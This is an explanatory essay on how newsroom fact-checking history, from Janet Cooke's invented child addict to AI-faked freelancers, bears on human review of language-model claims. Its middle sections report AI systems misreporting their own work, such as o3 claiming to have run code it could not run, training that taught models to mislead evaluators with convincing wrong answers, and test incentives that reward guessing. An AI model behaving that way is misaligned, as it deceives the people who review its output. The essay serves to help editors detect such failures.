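# What newsroom verification history teaches about human review of AI-generated claims

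## How newsrooms check a story and where AI text now enters

Newsroom verification means checking whether the statements in a news story are true, both before and after publication. Newspapers and magazines developed it over the twentieth century through working habits, specific jobs and occasional scandals, and practices vary between publications. Most of it consists of people reading what someone else wrote and deciding whether to approve it. Anyone who reviews the output of a language model, a program that writes text by predicting likely continuations, is in much the same position. The reviewer did not write the text or see the events it describes, and has to decide how much to take on trust.

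A *claim* is a single statement that a checker can find to be true or false, such as a quotation, a date or an event. A *source record* is the original material a checker can compare the claim with, such as a recording, a transcript, a document or a source's contact details. A *sign-off* is a named person's approval to release a text or let others act on it.

A reporter who hears "fifteen" and types "fifty" has made an honest error, which anyone can find by playing the recording. *Fabrication* means that a person or a machine invented a claim, quotation, person or event and presented it as fact, so there is no recording to play. Comparing the story with the record exposes an honest error, but it exposes an invention only if the checker insists on seeing the record and treats a missing one as a warning. A *hallucination* is a false claim that a language model produces in the same fluent form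 as a true one. Some hallucinations resemble slips, like a garbled date, and some are quotations that nobody ever spoke. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, but that makes little difference to the checker, because an invented quotation has no source either way.

### One story, from notes to page

In a hypothetical example, a city council votes 5–4 to close a public swimming pool. A reporter attends and records the meeting, gets the engineer's repair estimate, and afterwards phones a swimming coach. Her story will say that repairs would cost $2.3 million, the pool opened in 1961, the coach called the vote "a betrayal", and one councillor's brother owns the land next door.

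The reporter is the only person who has seen all the material. Before filing, she can play back the recording, compare her figure with the estimate and ring the councillor for a response. Newsrooms also give her written rules. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report that grew out of a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, mentions style guides and attribution standards such as the "two-source rule", which requires a second source to confirm what the first says.

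The draft then enters the editing chain, the sequence of editors who each read and approve a story before publication. The assigning editor, who gave the reporter the job, reads the draft and can ask her whether the story makes sense, whether the councillor has had a chance to reply, and how she knows about the land. She usually answers out loud, and he seldom asks to hear the tape, so his judgement of the story depends largely on how much he trusts her.

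The copy desk sees only the text. A copy editor corrects spelling and house style, checks the arithmetic, and will notice that a 5–4 vote needs nine councillors when the story mentions seven. She may check 1961 against the paper's archive, but she can't tell whether the coach said "betrayal". A lawyer reads the story only if something in it could bring a lawsuit, which here is the sentence about the brother's land. The lawyer will want the property record for that sentence but probably won't check the coach's quote.

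By now four people have read the story, but only the person who wrote down the coach's words has compared them with any record.

In the newspaper model, the reporter is responsible for accuracy and editors read for sense, which suits same-day deadlines. Schellmann and colleagues write that stories are normally edited extensively but only occasionally get legal review or a designated fact-checker, and that reporters check their own facts for most breaking news and deadline work.

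Some magazines, including *The New Yorker* and Germany's *Der Spiegel*, instead hand the story to a fact-checker, a person other than the writer or the story's editor who tests its claims one by one. For the pool story, the checker would get the reporter's notes, her recording and the estimate, then check the vote against the council minutes, the cost against the engineer's document and the year against the city archive. The checker would also phone the coach to check the quotation. That call would establish that the coach exists, which the newspaper's editors took for granted.

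A separate fact-checker needs hours or days for each article. Schellmann and colleagues note that fact-checkers are often freelance or entry-level staff whom others can easily overrule. The newspaper and magazine models overlap, since a newspaper may assign a checker to a long investigation and a magazine may publish a quick web item without one.

Once a story is published, other people can check it. The coach can call to say she never spoke to anyone. The councillor's brother can complain or sue, and a rival reporter can look for the coach and fail to find her. The paper can respond with a correction, an editor's note or a retraction. Some publications have also employed an ombudsman to investigate complaints about their work; *The New York Times* called its ombudsman the public editor. These checks draw on people who know the facts independently of the reporter, but they happen after readers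 have seen the story and depend on someone reporting the error.

### Where AI text comes in

A reporter in the same newsroom might now ask a language model to summarise the city's 300-page budget and take the $2.3 million from the summary. She might also search the web for the pool's history and read machine-written text without knowing it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% among the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% among the least linked. The least linked group is made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, and the history of a town swimming pool is likely to be on one of those sites.

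She could also give the model her notes and have it write the draft. When she writes a story herself, each sentence starts from something she has seen, heard or written down, but a sentence in the model's draft may have no such source. The newspaper model of checking depends on the reporter's first-hand knowledge, and for a sentence like that she is only the first reader. Volume makes this worse. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, described a reporter producing more than 50 stories a day for the business site Quartz. In a ten-hour day, that leaves less than twelve minutes for all the work on each story.

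*FAccT-Checked*, a review of about 200 works on journalism and AI (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), argues that editorial judgement passes to language models through working habits and workflow design, without any explicit policy decision.

Newsrooms also receive finished text from outside. Local papers reprint wire stories, and a desk can use a model to shorten, reword or translate them. Guest writers send in opinion pieces, and the big American papers disagree about whether they may use AI. According to *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026), *The New York Times* bars AI from the drafting of guest essays, and *The Washington Post* makes guest writers confirm that they did not use it. *The Wall Street Journal*'s opinion editor defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had openly written with AI, saying that what matters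 is whether the argument is the author's own. The *Times* and the *Post* rely largely on the contributor's word to enforce their bans.

### How much of it there is

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles from the online editions of 1,528 American newspapers between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, a commercial detector that classifies text as human-written or AI-generated based on its wording. Pangram labelled about one article in eleven as at least partly AI-generated, with 5.2% labelled AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, meaning that only some passages looked human-written.

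AI use was uneven. Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 had 1.7% of their articles flagged, compared with 9.3% for smaller papers. A minority of heavy users raised the smaller papers' average, and half of those papers were under 3%. Weather stories had the highest rate of any topic, at 27.7%, while crime stories were near 5%.

Some of the figures concern text that came from outside the newsroom. Among articles that closely resembled one another, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the exact copies and 14.3% of the reworded ones AI-generated, which is consistent with desks using models to rewrite syndicated copy. Among articles that looked human-written and had a quotation long enough to test, 3.4% contained a quotation that looked machine-written. Russell and colleagues give the example of a *Calexico Chronicle* story about a school grant, in which the quotation was probably already machine-written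 when it reached the reporter. A reporter can copy such a quotation exactly, and it would then pass a check against the source's emailed statement.

Readers seldom learned any of this. The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found no disclosure of AI use in 193 of them. They also found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers. The audit covered only what readers could see, so it doesn't show whether the editors who approved the articles knew about the AI use.

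They then manually checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. The researchers use "hallucination" for both groups, though most of those in the human-written articles were presumably ordinary errors. Invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events were typical. In a *Suncoast News* report on a Board of Commissioners meeting, most of the quotations did not match the transcript, and many were paraphrases with quotation marks around them. An article in *The Advocate-Messenger* about that newspaper's own history gave its print schedule as five days a week instead of two, an error anyone on the staff could have corrected.

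With only 100 articles in each group, the true share for AI-generated articles could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to a half. The gap between the groups is far too wide to be chance. Its cause is less clear, because nobody compared the same story written both ways. A newspaper that runs machine drafts may also have fewer editors, and thin editing may have contributed as much as the model to some of those 41 articles. The comparison also leaves out the mixed articles, where a person did at least some of the writing.

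### What depends on the detector

All of these results depend on Pangram's accuracy. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), a profile of Max Spero, reports that he and Bradley Emi, both authors on the study, founded the company that sells Pangram. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, whose test Russell and colleagues cite, found that it wrongly flags 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 150 articles in the whole collection, where it flagged roughly 17,000. Russell and colleagues found a similar rate when they ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone had a chatbot to write with, and it flagged five.

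A rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had called human, but on only 392 of 500 that Pangram had called AI-generated. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to how the two tools treat mixed text. If GPTZero were right every time, about a fifth of the articles labeled AI-generated would lose that label. Visokay and colleagues warn that a detector's error rates vary with the kind of page, so the raw share of texts it flags reflects those errors. They corrected their web estimate for this, but the 9% for newspapers is a raw share.

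Pangram did better in more recent tests. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, including Emi, ran a newer version on 9,687 English texts written by people in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), and it flagged none of them as AI. General-purpose models from several companies, given only a simple prompt, agreed with Pangram on 93–98% of 1,000 new news articles. The newspaper study's overall findings therefore look sound, to within a couple of percentage points.

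Pew Research Center (2026) found in a study of web text that detectors sometimes mistake a single human-written document for AI text, or the reverse, though very large collections still show clear patterns. On 25 November 2026 *The New York Times* ran a guest essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, and Pangram scored more than 70% of it as AI-generated. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* that Alpert denied using AI and said the essay had gone through several rounds of revision with the paper's editors. The score cannot settle who is right; that would take a source record, such as drafts or a log of the writing. Even when its score is correct, Pangram assesses only the wording and does not test whether the claims are true.

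The latest overall figure for American newspapers is still the one for summer 2025. The researchers' running tracker, AI News Audit (2025), has since added articles up to 12 June 2026 and rescored the collection with a newer version of Pangram, but it gives no new total. In August 2026, Albergotti ran a month's worth of guest columns from the *Times*, the *Post* and the *Journal* through Pangram. Of 310 columns, Pangram rated 10 as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16% together. Russell and colleagues had found 4.6% on the same papers' opinion pages a year earlier, but they also counted staff columnists, who are almost never flagged, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how fast the practice grew.

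*From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) used small samples and its own classifier to estimate that about 2.5% of items at three Turkish news outlets were AI-rewritten, much lower than the 9% in the United States. The US figure is probably too low by now, because the AI share of the web has been growing by about eight percentage points a year.

Mistakes have followed, enough of them that Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list. The scandals that strained newsroom checks the most are older, though, and people caused them:

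- 1980–81: Janet Cooke, *The Washington Post*
- 1998: Stephen Glass, *The New Republic*
- 2003: Jayson Blair, *The New York Times*
- 2014–15: "A Rape on Campus", *Rolling Stone*
- 2018: Claas Relotius, *Der Spiegel*

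## Why reporters invent facts and why language models do

In four of those five scandals, the reporter made things up. In the fifth, at *Rolling Stone*, the reporter believed a source's false account. A reporter who invents facts has something to gain and a fair idea of which checks to avoid. A language model's false claims arise differently, so a check that catches one kind of falsehood may miss the other.

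### What a reporter gains by inventing

Suppose the swimming coach hasn't rung back by half past five and the story is due at six. Without a quotation from her, the story has only a vote count and a repair bill. The reporter knows roughly what she would say and could make up a quotation in ten seconds. This is about the mildest form of deadline pressure, and an editor would probably accept the quotation because nothing in it would be surprising.

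Ambition can produce bigger inventions. By her own later account, Janet Cooke spent weeks looking for a child heroin addict her editors were eager to read about. She failed to find him and wrote the story anyway. It won a 1981 Pulitzer Prize, which the *Post* had to return. Claas Relotius told *Der Spiegel* that he was afraid of failing, and that the fear grew as he became more successful. Both gave these explanations after they were exposed, when they had reason to prefer a sympathetic motive, and fabricators who have not been caught have left no explanations.

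Editors also tend to reward the kinds of stories that invention improves most. Salon's *When a star reporter is faking it* (2018), a commentary by a former section head, lists stories that confirm a stereotype, overturn expectations or move readers. *Der Spiegel* conceded that an editor's first reaction to copy like Relotius's is to be pleased rather than suspicious. The commentary's author, who was once fooled by a serial fabricator at the *Village Voice*, thinks such writers last because their prose sounds like reporting. Prize juries see even less of the evidence, since they usually judge the published story and assume that the publication checked it.

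Reporters who invent facts often run little risk of being caught, as with the coach's quotation in the pool story. They can lower the risk further by choosing distant places and people who are hard to trace. Dominic Lasorsa and Jia Dai found this pattern when they compared deceptive stories with genuine ones.

As a crude calculation, if a vivid story adds 1 to a reporter's career when it stands and exposure subtracts 20, inventing helps the reporter on average only when the chance of getting away with it is above 20/21, or about 95%. Most reporters wouldn't invent at any odds, and those who do probably never work them out. An invented bystander in a foreign city may well clear 95%, but an invention about the coach may not, because the coach lives in town and reads the paper.

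### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, argue that ordinary training makes such answers likely.

A language model is first trained on a huge body of text, from which it learns what text usually looks like. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so if one appears once or never in the training text, the model can produce a plausible date but has little basis for choosing the right one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output should be at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. For arbitrary facts, this implies a minimum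 error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Local news is full of facts like that. The year the pool opened may appear on only one web page, and the coach's opinion of the vote might not appear on any.

Developers then tune the model further and compare it with others on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always does better. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing in an exam. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

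Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose chance of being right is *c*, the average score from answering is:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *c* − *t*, so answering scores higher than "I don't know" only when *c* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 here by mistake.) At 60% confidence, answering averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 90% confidence, answering averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer.

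Newspapers already have a way to say that information is missing. A reporter who writes "The coach did not respond to a request for comment" can file on time without a quotation, with little harm to anyone. An editor who treats that sentence as a failure is grading reporters the way tests grade language models when they give no credit for "I don't know."

The reporter's calculation has the same form as the model's, but she knows the claim is false, so her odds are the chance that nobody notices. For the model, *c* is the chance that the claim is true. Many of its guesses will therefore be right, and a reviewer who checks a few of them may trust the rest too much.

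The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of any commercial model's hallucination comes from grading. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a study of the rewards used in training itself, provides some evidence that the effect is real. It reports that right-or-wrong rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate and its wrong answers more frequent on other kinds of problem. When the researchers also scored the model on how well its stated confidence matched the outcome, both its accuracy and its confidence estimates improved. Kalai and colleagues point out that web search reduces hallucination but leaves the incentive to guess in place, because a guess still scores better than no answer when the search finds nothing.

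### Training that made wrong answers convincing

Developers also have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give more of the kinds that were rated highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who judge the answers.

In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them the passage and three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, more than almost anyone can read in three minutes. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Each group judged answers from before and after the training without knowing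 which was which.

| Task and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, predicted ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

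Correctness barely moved in any of the three. The evaluators spent as much time as before, or slightly more, so the difference came from the answers rather than from reduced effort. Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and an argument might switch from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented statistics looked authoritative. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes that the students usually looked for first. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often, which suggests that the evaluators' own weak spots were the cause.

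An editor who reads a draft for sense does much the same job as those evaluators, often with less time and without seeing the passage.

The models in this experiment were small and are now old, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems, but the general worry has held up better. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, cite 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which methods that made conversational AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. In May 2026 Forum AI, a company that audits chatbots, announced that the most polished answers, with the most impressive citations, were the most likely to hide factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). This finding doesn't establish that approval training caused the errors, but it does mean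 that reviewers who check less carefully when the citations look good are doing so where hidden errors are most likely.

### Reports of work that never happened

An editor who asks a reporter "did you ring the councillor?" can usually rely on a yes, but a model's yes is less reliable. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 without giving it any tool for running code. The model still wrote that it had run code to produce a prime number. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model defended its claim by inventing a copying mistake.

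More recent evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe how a new model behaved in testing. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card that Anthropic published in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It covers 886 sessions of real work inside the company and six recurring kinds of failure. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

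False reports are nevertheless becoming less common. According to Digital Applied (2026), the same card put the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. Even so, 4.6% is about one summary in 22, and these are tests of coding. Models could be more or less honest when reporting whether they compared every quotation with a transcript.

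A model's statement that it checked the quotations is another claim that a reviewer needs to verify against a record. That record is often available, because software that lets a model open files or search the web can log each action. If the log shows that the model never opened the transcript, the reviewer can tell without asking the model that it didn't check the quotations against it.

### How often chatbots get the news wrong

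*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC, is the largest human-judged study of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue and 31% had serious sourcing problems. The widely quoted 45% includes missing context and confusion of opinion with fact, so the closest figure to a rate of false claims is the 20% of answers with major accuracy problems, such as hallucinated details and outdated information. The EBU (2025) press release reported that Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, and also noted some improvement on an earlier BBC study.

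Two larger tests followed in 2026, with different methods. Over two weeks in February, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The best four got more than 90% right. Without answer options, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points for the best systems and by 16 to 17 on average.

Most of the mistakes began with the search. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the researchers' own summary, attributes 38.8% of errors to finding nothing relevant and 32.7% to answering from a different source on the same topic. Asked about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, one model answered 10%, from an English-language industry site, but the figure in the BBC Hindi article was 7%. When a model found the right article, it almost always read it correctly. A reviewer can catch mistakes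 like the one about sailors by opening the cited page and checking whether it is the document the claim should rest on.

The same chatbots did much worse when the question contained a small falsehood. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but only between 19% and 70% on these. The most vulnerable model accepted the falsehood 64% of the time. A reporter who misremembers a detail and asks a chatbot about it may therefore get an answer that repeats her mistake and adds supporting material.

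Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports on 12,542 longer answers from four chatbots. AI judges scored the answers after the company had tuned the judges to agree with human experts 86% of the time. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

The two tests rank the chatbots almost in reverse. Grok came second in Suzgun and colleagues' test and last in Forum AI's, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was the weakest of the leading models in the first test and ChatGPT was the best in the second. The model versions and questions differed, and the AI judges may have made mistakes. Answer length could also explain part of the difference. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, an answer with 5 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has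 about a 33% chance. A model can therefore be highly accurate on single facts and still make an error in a third of its full-length answers, and a news story contains many claims. None of these rates applies directly to newsroom drafts, where the reporter may supply the notes and an editor may remove mistakes.

### The reporter and the model compared

A reporter who fabricates knows which sentences are false and can write the story to pass the checks she expects, for example by leaving out a surname or forging her notes. A model's errors usually aren't designed to evade checks, which makes review easier. Even a casual check would have found the wrong print schedule in *The Advocate-Messenger*'s article about itself. But an editor used to human fabricators will be suspicious of perfect quotations and overly vivid characters, and many of the errors Forum AI found were dull, such as a stock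 price off by a few dollars or a market date off by a day. Claude attributed two quotations to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, when NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Anyone who opened the NPR story would have seen the mistake, but little in the wording would have prompted them to open it.

Spot checks work better on reporters than on language models because reporters fear being caught. If an editor checks one quotation in ten, a reporter who fakes several has a fair chance of losing her career, so the check also discourages her from faking the quotations the editor doesn't check. A model has no career to lose, so checking a random tenth of its claims finds, on average, a tenth of its errors and deters none of the others. Developers can change what training rewards, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early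 method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. A newsroom that buys a finished model can do little of this itself, so it has to check more of the model's text than it would of a reporter's.

An honest reporter remembers how she learned something, so when an editor asks "how do you know?", the editor can learn from any hesitation as well as from the answer. A model answers the same question by generating more text, which may be as unfounded as the original claim. The question is therefore much less useful unless someone has kept a log of the model's searches and files. With that log, the reviewer has a fuller record than most reporters keep of their own work.

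Volume makes review harder. The American newspaper audit found hallucinated claims in 41 in 100 AI-generated articles. At that rate, a desk producing 50 such stories a day would publish about 20 with at least one hallucinated claim. No reporter could keep up that pace by hand, and one who tried would draw attention. One reporter's inventions also usually appear under one byline, whereas copies of the same model can give the same wrong date to many newsrooms, and agreement between two papers may then look like confirmation. Once someone identifies the error, though, every newsroom can search for it.

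A reviewer can also rerun a model's work, which is an advantage over an interview. Asking the question again in several fresh sessions takes little effort, and answers that differ, like the three birthdays, are a sign of guessing. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* did this on a larger scale. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The answers to many of the 22 questions it analysed were reliable, but it also found a handful of clear failures of consistency, along with outdated information that chatbots presented as current. Rerunning a question can expose inconsistent answers but does little to expose outdated ones, because a model that relies on the same old web page each time will give the same wrong answer.

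## Writers and sources who did not exist

Before anyone compares a quotation with a recording, somebody has to confirm that the speaker exists and was in a position to know the facts. For the pool story, one phone call to the swimming coach would confirm both. Editors often skip that call because almost everyone named in a newspaper is real, and asking a colleague for proof can sound like an accusation.

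### An eight-year-old called Jimmy

On 28 September 1980 the front page of *The Washington Post* carried "Jimmy's World", Janet Cooke's account of an eight-year-old heroin addict whose mother's boyfriend injected him. The boy did not exist, and after Cooke confessed the following April, the paper invited its ombudsman, Bill Green, to find out how the story had got into print. Green (1981) published his findings four days later in *THE PLAYERS*. Cooke refused to see him, so his account relies on her colleagues' memories.

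Cooke had done real reporting on heroin in Washington and had two hours of taped interviews and 145 pages of notes. When she mentioned an eight-year-old addict to the city editor, Milton Coleman, he told her that was the front-page story and sent her to find the boy. About three weeks later she said she had found one. Coleman let her promise the mother anonymity and didn't ask for the mother's name or address. The managing editor, Howard Simons, told Cooke to give the boy's identity to Coleman and said, half joking, that he didn't want to know it himself.

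Cooke then wrote Coleman a 13½-page memo describing the boy's T-shirt and the plastic on the sofa, and quoting the boyfriend at length. It included the name "Tyrone", and Coleman also learned of a school and a general neighbourhood. He asked someone who knew about heroin whether Cooke had described an injection correctly, and she had. So the scene was possible, but no editor had met the boy or his mother.

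The paper made two decisions about the story that would have been sensible if the boy and his family had been real. Its lawyer suggested changing the boyfriend's origin from Atlanta to "the South" and cutting a mention of public housing, because either detail might help someone trace the family. Bob Woodward, who ran the local news staff, kept a separate category for stories that risked a libel suit or criminal charges. This story stayed out of that category because its subjects were anonymous and so couldn't be libeled.

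Each editor also relied on the others, and none of them had checked. Coleman said afterwards that he had half-consciously expected the editors above him to catch anything he missed, and he thought they had assumed he knew. The name in the memo led to a newsroom rumour that Coleman knew who the child was, and as late as February editors were still repeating it to reporters who had doubts.

Many people at the paper had doubts. Courtland Milloy, a reporter, drove around with Cooke for seven hours looking for a second child addict, noticed that she couldn't point out Jimmy's house, and told Coleman he was losing faith in the story. Coleman suspected Milloy was jealous. Vivian Aplin-Brownlee, Cooke's first editor at the *Post*, told Coleman she had never believed the story. Cooke's flatmate had looked through her notes and found nothing about the boy, but didn't tell an editor until the day the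 story collapsed.

The police spent 17 days searching for the boy. Early on, the mayor incorrectly announced that the city knew the boy and was treating him, which reassured the paper's top editors. When Simons asked Coleman to visit the boy with Cooke, Cooke said the family had moved to Baltimore. Simons now had misgivings, but he asked how anyone could "prove a negative". This wrongly put the burden of proof on the doubters, when Cooke had never had to produce evidence that the boy existed.

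Editors discovered Janet Cooke's fabrication after noticing errors in her biography. When she won the Pulitzer Prize in April 1981, the Associated Press (AP) published a biographical sketch that listed a Vassar degree, a master's from the University of Toledo and study at the Sorbonne. Editors at *The Toledo Blade*, where she had worked before, saw that it didn't match their own information and told the AP. Vassar's records showed one year of classes. Nobody at the *Post* had checked the form the sketch was based on, although it differed from the résumé in her personnel file. Coleman took her to a hotel bar and checked her degree with one call to Vassar. Editors read her notes only after that, and found no sign of an interview with a child using heroin.

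An editor can check a claimed degree against the university's records. "Jimmy's World" contained hardly anything that a clerk at Vassar or an editor in Toledo could have looked up, and the promise of secrecy made this seem normal.

Green argued that a reporter's promise to a source cannot bind the supervising editor. He thought the paper shouldn't run a story if the reporter won't give the editor the source's name, even if it loses some true stories. He also wanted the paper to check every new employee's credentials thoroughly. An editorial of 17 April 1981, quoted by WNYC Studios, urged every publication to make sure its editors can learn a source's identity when they need to. The *Post*'s written standards came to require that at least one editor know the source of anything it publishes.

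Requiring a name alone would not have stopped Cooke. Under questioning, she gave her editors full names for the imaginary boy, his mother and the boyfriend, and a street where she said they lived. But an editor can visit an address, and when Coleman drove her to the street that evening, she couldn't find the house.

### Freelancers known only by email

Cooke worked in the same building as her editors, but many editors never meet the freelancers they publish. A language model can now write a freelancer's pitch, replies to the editor and article.

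In May 2025 *Wired* published a story by a freelancer using the name Margaux Blanchard about couples who marry in online spaces such as Minecraft. *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025) quotes the magazine's account of what happened. The editor discussed framing and rates with the writer, who answered notes promptly and amiably. The story didn't get a proper fact-check or the usual senior edit. Then the writer couldn't supply the details that *Wired*'s payment system needed, and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the text through two AI detectors, and both classified it as human-written. *Wired* concluded that the story was an AI fabrication only after looking more closely at its details.

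Jacob Furedi, who edits the newsletter *Dispatch*, caught Blanchard before publishing anything. According to Joshi's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news*, the pitch was about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secretive training ground for death investigators. Furedi grew suspicious when he looked for more details, and he alerted the trade publication Press Gazette, which could not verify the named people in most of Blanchard's articles. *Index on Censorship* had run a Blanchard piece about the difficulties journalists face in Guatemala, and Press Gazette found that the experts in it had no online profiles.

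Business Insider had published two first-person essays by Blanchard. After a wider investigation, it removed 38 essays over doubts about the authors' identity or truthfulness, Tobitt reports. Personal essays are especially vulnerable to invented writers because the writer is often the only source, so editors may have nobody else to call.

In April 2026 the *Mississippi Free Press* ran an opinion column about the gig economy. Its opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, noticed nothing odd until the author billed him under another name. He then tried the social media links in the author's emails, which were all dead or nonexistent, and found an editor who had already caught the same person. Edwards could have made those checks before publication. Here and at *Wired*, the first effective identity check came from the payment process, which happened to require details that the editors had not requested.

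An editor can learn less from payment about a writer who mainly wants influence. In September 2026 several Canadian websites took down articles by "Daniel Robson". The sites couldn't verify his identity and thought AI had probably generated it, according to Kestler-D'Amours (2026), in *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona*. A reply to an email shows only that someone reads the account, and the writer described in Türkiye Today's *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026) worked by email and rarely phoned.

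How Robson was exposed is less certain. Türkiye Today credits its own reporting, but five days before its article appeared, the Canadian policy magazine Policy Options (2026) had publicly explained that it removed his piece because it could not resolve its concerns about who he was.

On 19 June 2026, *Science* published a story about the heartbeat's effect on the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist who had not written it. An editor who looked her up would have found the pitch more convincing, because her articles and expertise were real. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* reports that both the editors and the scientists quoted had dealt with the impostor only by email.

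The deception failed because editors elsewhere contacted the real Williams. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, describes how two experienced editors at *Nature*, one of whom knew Williams personally, needed several rounds of emails to realise that something was wrong. *Science* removed the story in September. Williams said it had already paid the impostor by then, so the payment process did not expose the fraud in this case.

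The Columbia Journalism Review calls the *Science* story accurate, but Cutts notes that two of its quotations came from other writers' stories. The impostor had therefore not done all the reporting that the article implied. A text can be mostly true and still misrepresent where its claims came from.

### When earlier publication counts as proof

An editor who receives a pitch from a stranger will usually search for the writer's name. If the search finds articles in respectable publications, the editor becomes less wary, and publishing another article makes the next editor a little less wary still. In this *trust cascade*, editors treat earlier publication as proof of identity, although perhaps nobody ever checked who the writer was.

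Victoria Goldiee had published in *The Guardian*, the design magazine *Dwell* and the *Journal of the Law Society of Scotland* before she answered an open call for pitches from The Local, a Toronto magazine. Its executive editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, accepted her idea but then found no trace of the Canadian articles she claimed to have written. A doctor she said she had interviewed had never spoken to her, and people quoted in her older articles also denied speaking to her. Four publications took her work down.

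Four bylines are stronger evidence that a writer exists if each outlet checked independently. Suppose each outlet's check would catch half of all fake writers. A fake would pass four independent checks one time in 16. But if only the first outlet checks and the next three rely on the earlier bylines, the fake would get all four bylines half the time.

The same thing happens with quoted sources. News outlets had quoted "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, more than 30 times before Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her profile because her details were false. An editor or a chatbot searching for her would have found her quoted in Forbes, Vice and *Glamour*.

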